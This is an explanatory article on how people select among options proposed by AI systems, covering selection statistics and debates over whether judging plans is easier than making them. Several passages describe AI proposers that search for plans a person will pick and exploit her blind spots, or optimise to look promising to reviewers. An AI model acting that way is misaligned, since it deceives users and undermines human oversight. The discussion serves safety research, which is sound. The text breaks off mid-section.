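# How people choose among options generated by AI systems, and the limits of that choice

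## What choosing among AI proposals involves

An AI system can answer a request with several options and leave the decision to a person. Travel assistants offer a handful of hotels, image generators return a grid of pictures, and research agents suggest ways to run an experiment. *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026) describes the usual routine in design work, in which the designer supplies a prompt or a sketch, the system produces several candidates, and the designer compares them, selects and refines. The AI system is the *proposer*, the person or group who picks is the *selector*, and the set of options the selector sees is the *menu*. Some AI safety researchers also recommend this arrangement as a way for people to stay in charge of very capable systems. In one version, the open-agency proposal, AI systems draft plans and people decide which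 to adopt.

### From a request to a booking

Suppose a traveller with a budget of 900 euros asks an assistant for three plans for a long weekend in Naples away from the crowds, then books one. There are six steps between the request and the trip.

The traveller first states a goal, which leaves out most of what matters to her. Even what she does state may have little effect. In Observer's *A.I. Is Rewriting Travel Discovery. Can Booking Platforms Keep Up?* (2026), Dmitry Buenkov, who co-founded a travel app, describes watching a man ask an early AI planner for ideas for London. The man had named brutalist architecture as an interest, but the planner suggested Big Ben and Covent Garden. When he asked again, it added the Barbican and kept the other two. Buenkov concedes that this was one user and one product, but the man could not have fixed the list when choosing from it.

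Next the proposer generates or gathers options, and then something discards most of them and ranks the rest. The selector never sees this third step, so it is easy to overlook. Google describes a restaurant tool that searches several reservation platforms for tables matching the user's criteria and shows a "curated list". For flights, Byers (2026) reports in *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* that Google's AI Mode draws on more than 300 airlines and travel sites. As Buenkov points out, a hotel can have rooms free and still miss the shortlist, which makes it effectively unavailable to the traveller.

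The system then shows the menu, which in AI Mode is a visual list of hotels with guest reviews and a few factors to compare. In the fifth step, which is usually the shortest, the traveller picks a hotel.

Last, a person or an AI agent carries out the choice. In the process Byers describes, the user chooses a booking partner and a room type, checks the cancellation policy and pays. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announces a feature that lets an AI agent complete the purchase once the user has approved it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card before confirming, but approval does not guarantee that the order goes through. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) reports a law firm's example of how this step can go wrong, in which an AI concierge booked a non-refundable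 hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller who was flying to Naples, Italy.

Many travellers still make the booking themselves. In PYMNTS's *Expedia Says Travelers Plan With AI Agents but Book Direct*, Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, says that agents are strongest at discovery and that people prefer to book with brands they trust. Sometimes travellers have to book for themselves. Stoltz (2026) reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers.

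### What fixes the outcome

A plan's *true value* is how good it would be if someone carried it out. The quality of the weekend depends on how good the best plan on the menu is, how reliably the traveller finds it, and how closely the booking matches it. For example, suppose there are three menus of three plans each, with true values on a scale from 0 to 100. A sharp selector always finds the best plan, while a careless one picks at random.

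| Menu | True values | Sharp selector | Careless selector, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 40, 45, 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Good | 60, 75, 90 | 90 | 75 |
| Uneven | 0, 40, 95 | 95 | 45 |

The sharp selector gets 50 from the poor menu, while the careless selector gets 75 on average from the good menu and never less than 60, so here skill in choosing cannot make up for what the proposer left out. The careless selector does equally badly with the poor and uneven menus because their averages are the same, but the sharp selector scores 45 points more with the uneven one. Skill in choosing helps a lot when the options differ widely in value and very little when they are near-copies.

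Execution multiplies all this. Let *B* be the true value of the best option, *q* the chance that the selector finds it, *M* the average value of what the selector takes otherwise, and *f* the chance that the booking goes through as chosen. If a botched booking is worth nothing, the expected outcome is

*f* × (*q* × *B* + (1 − *q*) × *M*).

For the careless selector with the good menu, *q* is one third, *B* is 90 and *M* is 67.5, which gives the 75 in the table when *f* is 1. If the assistant botches one booking in three, the 75 falls to 50, and the advantage over the sharp selector with the poor menu and a flawless booking has gone. (A non-refundable room on the wrong continent is worth less than nothing, so in practice the advantage disappears sooner.)

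Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, similarly split the problem for groups inventing products into four variables: the average quality of the ideas, their number, their variance, and the group's ability to discern which are good. The first three determine how good the best idea is likely to be, and the fourth concerns selection. They leave out execution because they define an idea's quality as its expected value given the best further use of resources. They argue that most organisations would rather have 99 terrible ideas and one superb one than 100 decent ones. That preference makes sense only for a group that can find the superb idea, since a group picking at random would do far better with the 100 decent ones. In their experiment, groups whose members worked alone before meeting produced about three times as many ideas per unit of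 time as groups that worked together throughout, and their ideas were better on average. The groups that started alone were also better at identifying their best ideas, though both kinds of group were weak in absolute terms at judging quality.

### Judged value and what happens to it under pressure

The traveller cannot see the true values of her three plans. She has only each plan's *judged value*, which is how good it looks to her beforehand. A hotel might look like an 85 because of a good photograph of its roof terrace but turn out to be a 55 because there is a nightclub next door. Picking the plan with the highest judged value tends to select for such overestimates as well as for real quality, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

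The gap between the two values is hard to measure because someone has to carry out the options. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured it for research ideas in natural language processing. Expert reviewers had already scored a set of ideas, some from human experts and some from an AI agent. The researchers then randomly assigned ideas to 43 other experts, who each spent an average of 103 hours turning an idea into experiments and a short paper. Another panel scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, the overall score fell from 5.38 to 3.41 for the AI ideas and from 4.60 to 3.97 for the human ideas. The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ideas.

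Someone choosing by the first set of scores would have leaned towards the AI ideas, but the second set does not support that choice. Nor does it establish that the human ideas were better, because the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once. The second scores are also still opinions, though informed by results. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer systems. Si and colleagues' evidence about the judges is harder to dismiss. In most cases, scores before execution correlated only weakly with scores afterwards.

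Judged value becomes a worse guide when somebody works to raise it. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Guest ratings, for example, may track hotel quality fairly well until hotels start offering a free drink for five stars. How much less accurate the measure becomes depends partly on *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly a search or training process selects for options that score high on it. A traveller who picks the best-rated of three hotels applies very little pressure, while a hotel chain that tests a thousand descriptions of the same room and keeps the one that sells best applies much more.

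AI developers apply such pressure through *preference training*, which adjusts a model to produce outputs like those people chose in comparisons. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt from best to worst. The developers then broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses yielded 36 comparisons.

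Comparisons like these can train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. It gives the higher score to whichever of two Naples itineraries annotators would probably have picked. Developers then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model can score far more outputs than annotators could read, but using its scores this way turns a prediction of human judgement into a target, the situation Goodhart's law describes. Another technique, direct preference optimisation, trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but still aims to match people's picks.

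### Three sources of options

Three plans on a screen can have very different origins, and the traveller cannot tell which from looking at them.

A timetable search that lists every morning train to Naples in order of departure is *indifferent to being picked*, meaning that neither its design nor its output depends on which train a traveler takes. A language model can come close to this if its training scored plans on something other than human choices, such as whether the connections exist and the prices add up. Its plans may still be bad and the traveler may still misjudge them, but her blind spots did not affect which plans the model offered.

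A preference-trained assistant is different because its options come from a system trained on past picks. If annotators tended to favour itineraries with exact times, the assistant will tend to produce exact times, including wrong ones that the annotators did not check. Errors that past selectors shared thus reappear in the options. Each pick also gives the system little information. In an early interface that Shi lists, annotators watched two short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and pressed left or right for the better one, up for a tie or down for "can't tell". Buenkov similarly complains that in travel data, a booking does not reveal whether the guest chose the hotel for its price, location or atmosphere.

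The third kind of proposer *searches for whatever will be picked*. It drafts, say, ten thousand plans, predicts how likely this particular traveller is to book each one, and shows her the top three. A plan can reach the top because it suits her or because she will not notice its faults. The search does not distinguish between the two, so it can show her misleading plans without anyone having intended to deceive her.

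Real products combine these. For example, a product can draw many outputs from a preference-trained model and keep the one a reward model scores highest (best-of-*n*), which adds a search to a system shaped by past picks. The filtering step matters as well as the model. Observer describes discovery as the stage where a booking platform can show travellers higher-value properties, so a commercial ranking can be applied to options from a proposer that was itself indifferent.

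Arguments for and against leaving people to choose among AI proposals depend on which of these sources the person arguing has in mind. A defence that works for the timetable search may fail for the search over ten thousand plans, and an objection to that search may have little force against the timetable search.

### What arguments, experiments and observation can establish

Arguments and formal models show what follows from stated assumptions. If ideas are independent draws from one distribution, the expected quality of the best one depends on their number, average and spread, and no experiment is needed to confirm this. But the assumptions may not hold, because plans from a single AI system may be far from independent. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper by the developers of the language model of that name, reports that most of the proposals their AI agents made were variations within a direction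 a researcher had already fixed. Formal models also cannot show how large people's errors in judgement are.

Experiments can measure how reliably people choose among AI proposals, at least when someone knows the right answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studies teams answering questions with suggestions from two AI systems. One analysis covers only cases where a team revised its answer, had conflicting candidates to choose from, and had at least one correct answer available, so it measures how well teams chose rather than how good their options were. Excluding cases where the two systems agreed and the team adopted their answer, teams that relied on their own knowledge of the subject ended up right 90.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for picks that appeared random. The comparison is imperfect because nobody assigned teams a method of choosing, and they may have used their knowledge mostly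 on questions they found easier. A larger limit is that some choices, such as how to spend a weekend in Naples, have no known right answer. Researchers must then pay to have the options carried out, as Si and colleagues did, or rely on other people's opinions of them.

The *Atria Dawn* developers collected 769 task records from 56 participants in their own project. For decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern, at 55.4%, was that the AI proposed options and a human selected one. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of such decisions when options that people had proposed themselves are included. These figures come from one developer's own staff, and they don't measure whether the chosen methods were better than the rejected ones. Finding that out would require running the rejected methods too.

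## The argument that judging a plan is easier than making one

Leaving the final choice to a person works as a safeguard only if that person can tell good plans from bad ones. Supporters usually argue that this takes less ability than making the plans. If so, people can stay in charge of systems that plan better than they do, much as a family can hire an architect without being able to design a house. Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Jan Leike have each based a proposal on this idea, though the proposals require different things of the person choosing.

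### Karnofsky's tool AI

The Singularity Institute was a charity that hoped to make advanced AI safe by giving it the right goals. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this was very unlikely to work. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for a set of goals, because complex plans usually fail when nobody gets feedback along the way.

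Karnofsky's alternative was *tool AI*. In his terms, an agent calculates which action would most increase some quantity and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leaves the user to act. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and look at another. Karnofsky granted that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect trickery, because he assumed that the program, like the timetable search, has no goal that the user's choice would serve.

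*Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, illustrates the appeal of this argument with a system asked to prevent human suffering. The system proposes two plans, one to kill everyone and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person shown both will find it easy to choose between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that answers from a very capable system would be much harder to judge. He imagined a system that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Even if the system explained why the protein should work, people could not confirm for themselves that the molecule would fold as predicted. Similarly, the only justification for a pawn move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree of billions of move sequences. Users could insist on plans they understand, but the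 system would then have to choose among explanations by predicting what each would lead users to believe. Yudkowsky thought that specifying this safely would raise the same sorts of problems as specifying goals for an agent. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion achieves.

A reader signing as Eli tried to meet these objections with a more detailed design. It generates hundreds or perhaps millions of plans, ranks them with a model of the user, and lets the user explore how the best ones would play out. Eli nearly wrote that the model should rank plans by how likely the user was to approve them, then realised that this could lead the system to deceive the user, and chose to rank them by how much the user would like them instead. Eli says the design still depends on solving four open problems, including how to stop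 the planner from finding plans that score well because of blind spots in the user model.

It is also unclear whether tools will stay tools. Yudkowsky observed that most software does not consult anyone (a car does not ask before changing its fuel mix), because human advice often isn't worth the trouble of getting it. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a later talk, argues more bluntly that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by asking it for the best action as commands to a robot and adding a simple loop. ChatGPT Wallet has already moved partway from tool to agent, since it buys things once the user has approved them.

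### Drexler's open-agency model

Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, divides the work among several roles in his *open-agency model*. Generative models propose many different plans, other models criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out within a schedule and a budget. A single model could fill several of these roles if given different instructions. Drexler (2023) writes in *Role Architectures* that "choice is a human function", which AI systems support with evaluations and explanations. He notes that people already plan trips this way, with booking as the bounded task at the end, and argues that the pattern scales up to jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug.

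Drexler's selector does not have to be especially good, because he wants to limit the stakes of any one proposal and have systems carry out plans in steps that people can review and revise. Under those conditions, a model that usually does roughly what people want and occasionally makes a serious mistake would be safe enough to use. For example, a traveller who books only the first night can still change hotels if a nightclub keeps her awake. Working in steps helps when mistakes show up early and people can reverse them, which is less likely when building a bridge than when planning a weekend away.

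Some readers of Drexler's proposal doubted that separating the roles would achieve so much. One pointed out that corporations also have many parts and can be very hard to redirect. Another thought the selection step contributed little, because a pick conveys few bits of information about what the selector wants.

### Leike's claim about research

Leike applied the idea to *alignment* research, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. While leading that work at OpenAI, he published *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), which proposes building a system that helps find better alignment techniques instead of trying to solve the whole problem at once. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) lists automated alignment research as one part of OpenAI's approach, alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI help for human evaluators. In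 2023, OpenAI announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with a four-year deadline. The team was to work out how to build a trustworthy human-level AI researcher and then use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to the podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023).

When an AI system produces alignment research, somebody has to recognise which of it is good. Leike argued in OpenAI's alignment plan that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with assistance. In the discussion under his 2022 post, he distinguished two versions of this claim. The strong version is that people can tell all the good proposals from the bad ones, or at least will never accept a bad one. He thought this was probably false. He was more optimistic about a weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals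 than at producing them.

He also said that wrongly accepting a proposal matters much more than wrongly rejecting one, because more computing can make up for rejections. Suppose one proposal in ten is good. A strict evaluator who approves a fifth of the good ones and none of the bad ones will approve only one proposal in 50, but every approval will be correct. A lenient evaluator who approves nine-tenths of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones will approve about one proposal in six, and half of those approvals will be mistakes. The lenient evaluator is a poor safeguard despite classifying nine out of ten proposals correctly.

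### What NP says about checking

The slogan "verification is easier than generation" gets much of its authority from computer science. Suppose the traveller with 900 euros has a list of 40 hotels, meals and excursions, each with a price, and wants to know whether any selection costs exactly 900 euros. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2⁴⁰ selections, or about 1.1 trillion. Trying them all would take her far longer than the weekend. But if somebody gives her a selection that works, she can confirm it with at most 39 additions.

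A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof of this kind. More exactly, a program must be able to check the proof in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, and no proof may pass the check when the true answer is "no". The class *P* contains the problems that a program can solve from scratch within such a limit. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P (written P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

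Checking a solution can be far easier than finding one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding them is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, a difference that internet security relies on.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people infer too much from such cases. He points out in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the claim that verification is easier than generation within NP is circular.

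Much of what people want from a plan is outside that class. The traveller can confirm that a selection costs 900 euros, but there is no short proof that it would give her the best weekend. Wentworth later made the same point about buying a refrigerator. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that one model was best by his long-term values, he could not check it, because he does not understand those values well enough to notice a false assumption about them. One reader replied that choosing a refrigerator is not a computational problem at all, because nobody has stated it precisely enough. That seems right, so P ≠ NP supports neither side of the argument about refrigerators or weekends.

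### The halting program

Wentworth also gave a precisely stated problem in which generation is easier than verification. The generation task is to write any program that *halts*, meaning that it eventually finishes instead of running for ever. One line that prints "hello" is enough. The verification task is to determine whether a given program halts, and no general method can do this.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody had a checker that correctly determined, for every program and every input, whether the program would halt. A programmer could then write a contrary program that reads another program's text and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the checker outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. When given its own text, the contrary program therefore halts exactly when the checker predicts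 that it will not, so the checker is not always correct.

The example of the one-line program is narrower than it first appears. Such a program is easy to write, but it is also easy to check, because any program without loops or calls to itself must finish. It is hard to check every program that anyone might submit. A commenter suggested a better example, producing a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Anybody can make one by multiplying, but someone who receives only the product would have to factor it to be sure. This is Cook's example with the difficulty moved from making to checking. The check is practically impossible unless the maker supplies the two primes, in which case it takes a split second.

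A related, more technical objection is that Wentworth's example fixes one proof system, in which the checker is given a program with no supporting argument, whereas NP is a class of problems and allows any valid form of proof. Suppose an algorithm *A* settles every case of a yes-or-no problem, either by finding a proof in some format or by reporting that none exists. We can then define a new format in which the proof is blank and the checker simply runs *A*. Checking in the new format takes no more computation than generating did in the old one. So if the problem stays fixed and the form of proof can vary, checking can never be harder than generating, and P ≠ NP adds that checking is sometimes far easier.

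The argument is valid but is little help to a human selector, because its checker succeeds by redoing the generator's work, which a person supervising a more capable planner cannot do. The argument also does not apply to the halting problem, because no algorithm decides every case. The argument's practical lesson is that a selector can require an explanation with the plan and reject any explanation that is too hard to follow.

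### Christiano's replies and Wentworth's rejoinders

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under Wentworth's post that most people base this intuition on everyday life. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell software is useful to them without being able to write it.

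He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. If someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, confirming the height takes very precise instruments and a definition of "tall". The customer can avoid this difficulty by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. They can reject that program without working out whether arithmetic is consistent.

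Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful plans works badly against an adversary, who looks for plans that the selector will wrongly find clear. He also doubted the everyday examples. He said reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

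Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how much checking has to achieve. Christiano held that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching a fault. This is plausible when the same proposer submits many plans and the selector survives the ones she misses. If she has an even chance of spotting each faulty plan, the probability that she misses all of ten faulty plans is about one in a thousand, and catching one gives her reason to distrust the rest. Christiano's view is less plausible for a single large project. In Wentworth's example, 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is wrong. If each part has a 1% chance of being wrong, the product works 37% of the time. An inspector who catches and corrects half the faults raises that to 61%, a big improvement that still leaves a 39% chance of failure. Wentworth adds that when the product fails,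 a worker may be unable to tell even in hindsight whether his own part was to blame.

Computer security was the hardest case for Christiano, since an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. He accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but said that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody correctly points it out, and that people will have AI systems to do this. Whether such AI critics work has to be tested by experiment. Another commenter objected that people want to know that the code does exactly what they intended, and confirming a series of faults never establishes that none remain. The traveller's price list has the same asymmetry. One selection proves that she can spend exactly 900 euros, but for long lists nobody knows of a comparably short proof that no selection will do it.

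Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that stays hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth said he would not expect to notice such cases even if they were common, so their apparent absence was very weak evidence that they were rare. As indirect evidence that they exist, he cited the unreliability of juries, arguing that ordinary people must often fail to follow a lawyer who correctly identifies a flaw in the other side's case. Another reader objected that juries may be unreliable because they misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria, which would be little evidence that they can't follow arguments.

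Christiano's response suggests ways to test the dispute. Researchers could look for problems that take one hour to recognise, or ten, or a hundred, and see how the difficulty grows. They could also study cases where the truth eventually becomes known, such as when someone claims that software is vulnerable and then attacks it successfully. He had looked at some results of a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed out the relevant lines. This is encouraging for judging flaws that someone has already found, but it doesn't show how often a human or AI reviewer would find them.

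Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, predicts that if he researched a random possession in depth, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would usually find it bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have no incentive to fix faults that do not affect sales. He expects alignment work by AI systems to disappoint in the same way, because the people ordering it do not know what to look for. One reader reported the opposite experience, saying that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features he had missed. Wentworth considers his prediction testable, but thinks testing it would take a lot of resources.

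Even if he is right about refrigerators, a buyer who misses the faults in one could hardly have built a better one. The example shows that judging is hard, but making may be harder still. The claim that judging is easier than making can therefore survive, but it doesn't show that choosing is a safeguard. A traveller who cannot judge a plan may still do well to take one if the options are good, but then her weekend goes well because of the proposer, and her choice has not protected her. Choosing keeps people in control only if judging is easy enough for them to do well, however hard it would have been for them to make the plan.

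### Which tasks fit the premise

Judging a plan is most clearly easier than making one when the requirements are explicit and the evidence is available before anyone commits to the plan. Sudoku is the standard example, and the train times and prices in an itinerary are also easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* adds that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, while anyone can quickly see whether it works. But software meets these conditions only in part. Wentworth imagines receiving a large piece of code from a contractor. Using it for a while would show whether it does roughly what he wanted, but not whether it has security holes. Tools for proving programs correct require a formal statement of what the program should do, and he says writing that statement can take as much work as writing the code.

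For some tasks, judging is harder than making. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike himself mentions that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing one's name is easier than deciding whether a given scribble is genuine. A member of the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify them. Their designers made them easy to check, and a proposer's output can sometimes be designed that way too. This doesn't help when the standard is a person's own long-term values, as with the refrigerator, or when only carrying out the plan would reveal the fault.

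Leike's plan depends on research being easier to judge than to produce, which is unsettled. In the talk, he claims that this is true of academic research, including alignment research. Wentworth's counterexample is a biology paper about inflammation during skull surgery. A careful reader can look for invented data or statistical fishing, but cannot reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is correct. Judging a research proposal is probably harder than judging a finished paper. In Si and colleagues' study, expert reviewers' scores for proposals mostly correlated only weakly with scores after execution.

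How well people judge work also depends on the field. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests that human evaluation has a decent record in biology, physics and computer science, where experiments correct mistakes, and a worse one in philosophy and futurism. Much alignment research resembles the first group, but some of it is conceptual, and Leike has conceded that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether a given piece of conceptual work is real progress. The essay first considers evaluation when AI systems are not actively working against people. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argued that evaluation loses its advantage as soon as a system optimises for what looks promising to a reviewer.

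Even without an adversary, learning to judge a plan can take more work than making one. In the same discussion, one participant said that recognising a good encryption scheme is plainly easier than inventing one. Another replied that, by his rough guess, designing AES, a widely used standard, took about a tenth of the effort that had already gone into learning to recognise a good scheme, including which attacks it would have to withstand. Even so, nobody can prove that AES is secure. If alignment is like that, people would have to do most of the work themselves before they could judge what an AI system offered them.

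## Formal models of how much a choice decides

A selector who judges plans well may still have little influence on the outcome, because the proposer decides most of each plan before the selector sees it. Formal models can quantify the selector's influence, but they measure it in quite different ways.

### The information in a pick

Picking one of *n* options conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pick from four plans therefore conveys at most 2 bits, and less if some plans are more likely to be picked than others. If a traveller takes the first plan listed 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, her pick conveys about 1.4 bits on average.

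The commenter who thought Drexler's selection step contributed little had this limit in mind. A plan for an advanced task contains kilobytes of information at the very least, and people need time to read each one. The commenter took four billion as an upper limit on the number of proposals they could afford to evaluate. Choosing one of four billion conveys 32 bits, or 4 bytes, so nearly everything in the plan must come from somewhere other than the choice. (The limit is generous. At a minute per proposal, one person would need about 8,000 years.)

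The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead, in which the proposer generates two plans at a time and people say which is better. Four billion plans would then yield two billion comparisons and up to two billion bits. Similarly, a traveller who picks one of 40 plans conveys at most 5.3 bits, but if she sees them as 20 successive pairs, she can convey 20 bits, as many as by picking one plan from about a million. But the proposer has to use each answer when it drafts the next pair, so even a proposer that began indifferent to being picked ends up adapting to her picks.

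However, the number of bits in a choice doesn't measure its importance. Choosing between a plan that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases takes a single bit. The commenter's calculation shows that people cannot write a long plan by picking among options, but they can still reject a terrible plan if the options include a better one.

### How far picking moves the output

Over many requests, best-of-*n* also changes the mix of outputs that people receive from a proposer. Researchers measure this change with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each output, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without selection and take the logarithm. They then average the results over the outputs that selection produces. The divergence is zero if selection doesn't change the mix. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat* (about 1.44 bits).

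The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-*n* from a single draw is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 0.64 nats for four options. It follows from ranking everything the proposer could produce by judged value, with each output at a position *u* from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the best of *n* draws has density *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the average of log(*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹) over the best of *n* draws, or log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*. That last average is −1/*n*, which gives the formula.

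Two bits is 1.39 nats, more than twice the 0.64 nats by which a pick from four shifts the output. The figures differ because the 2 bits measure what an observer who does not know the traveller's tastes could learn from her pick after seeing the four plans. An observer who knew her tastes perfectly would learn nothing, but her picks would still shift the output by 0.64 nats. The shift would be exactly log 4, or 1.39 nats, if she always received a random plan from the top quarter of the proposer's range, but the best of four plans falls in that quarter only 68% of the time.

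Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, each equally likely. The divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the judge sees, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that *n* draws rarely contain a repeat. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) argues that language models come close to this condition because they have so many possible responses. But two differently worded itineraries count as different outputs even if they send the traveller to the same hotel, so a large divergence in the text does not guarantee much change in the plan.

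Under the same conditions, the best of *n* outputs beats a single draw with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 80% for four draws and 99% for a hundred. The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 nats for ten draws to 3.6 for a hundred, so best-of-*n* applies fairly gentle optimisation pressure. "Beats" means that the judge gives a higher score, so these results hold whether the judge is right or wrong.

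### What picking adds in true value

Suppose that each plan's judged value is its true value plus an independent error, and that the true value and the error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An average plan then has a true value of 0. The selector takes the plan with the highest judged value.

| Options | Judged value of the pick | True value of the pick | True value with perfect judgement |
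|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Each option's judged value is the sum of its true value and an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest of ten draws from that distribution averages 1.54. Judged values have variance 2, so the highest of ten averages √2 × 1.54, or about 2.18. True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of that, and the option with the highest judged value has an average true value of 1.09.

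Picking is clearly worthwhile here, since the error-prone selector gains 71% as much as a perfect judge would at every menu size. But going from ten options to a hundred raises the true value of her pick by about 0.7 and its judged value by about 1.4, so her disappointment, the gap between the two, also grows by about 0.7.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that choosing by estimated value leads to such disappointment in general. The proof does not require normal distributions, only that the estimate for each option is right on average. The selector's pick has an estimated value at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so she overrates it by at least as much as she overrates the best option. Her errors do not affect which option is truly best, so on average she does not overrate that option. Her average disappointment therefore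 cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever errors can lead her to pick an inferior option.

If three hotels are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a traveller who picks the one that looks best will be disappointed by 0.85 on average, but would have done no better with either of the others. The average disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because errors then change the pick less often. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected their simulated figures for this effect, but the pattern remained.

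Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods. With normal distributions, the selector multiplies the difference between each estimate and the average by *b* = τ²/(τ² + *s*²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true values and *s* is the standard deviation of the error. When the two are equal, *b* is one half, as in the table. The adjustment can change which option is chosen if some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose τ is 1 and the average is 0. A hotel with hundreds of reviews is estimated at 1.5 with an *s* of 0.5, and a new hotel is estimated at 2 with an *s* of 1.5. The adjusted estimates are 1.2 and 0.6, so the traveller should choose the hotel with more reviews.

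*SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to an AI system that searches for better prompts. The measured improvements from successive rounds compound to 29.4%. The paper treats this figure as too optimistic because each round promoted a candidate partly for its lucky measurements. The noise was larger than the estimated spread in true effects, which puts *b* below one half. These researchers could estimate both the noise and the spread, but a traveller rarely knows how much hotels vary or how badly she judges them.

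The best correction also depends on whether the decision-maker cares about the error in the estimate for the selected option or about regret, the loss from not having picked the best one (*Valuing Winners*, 2026). With ten options in the table, the selector overrates her pick by 1.09 but loses only 0.45 compared with perfect judgement. The first figure matters to someone setting a budget, and the second to someone who just wants a good weekend.

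### When errors have heavy tails

In the normal model, more options always help. They may not help if a few errors are enormous, which can happen when errors are *heavy-tailed*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

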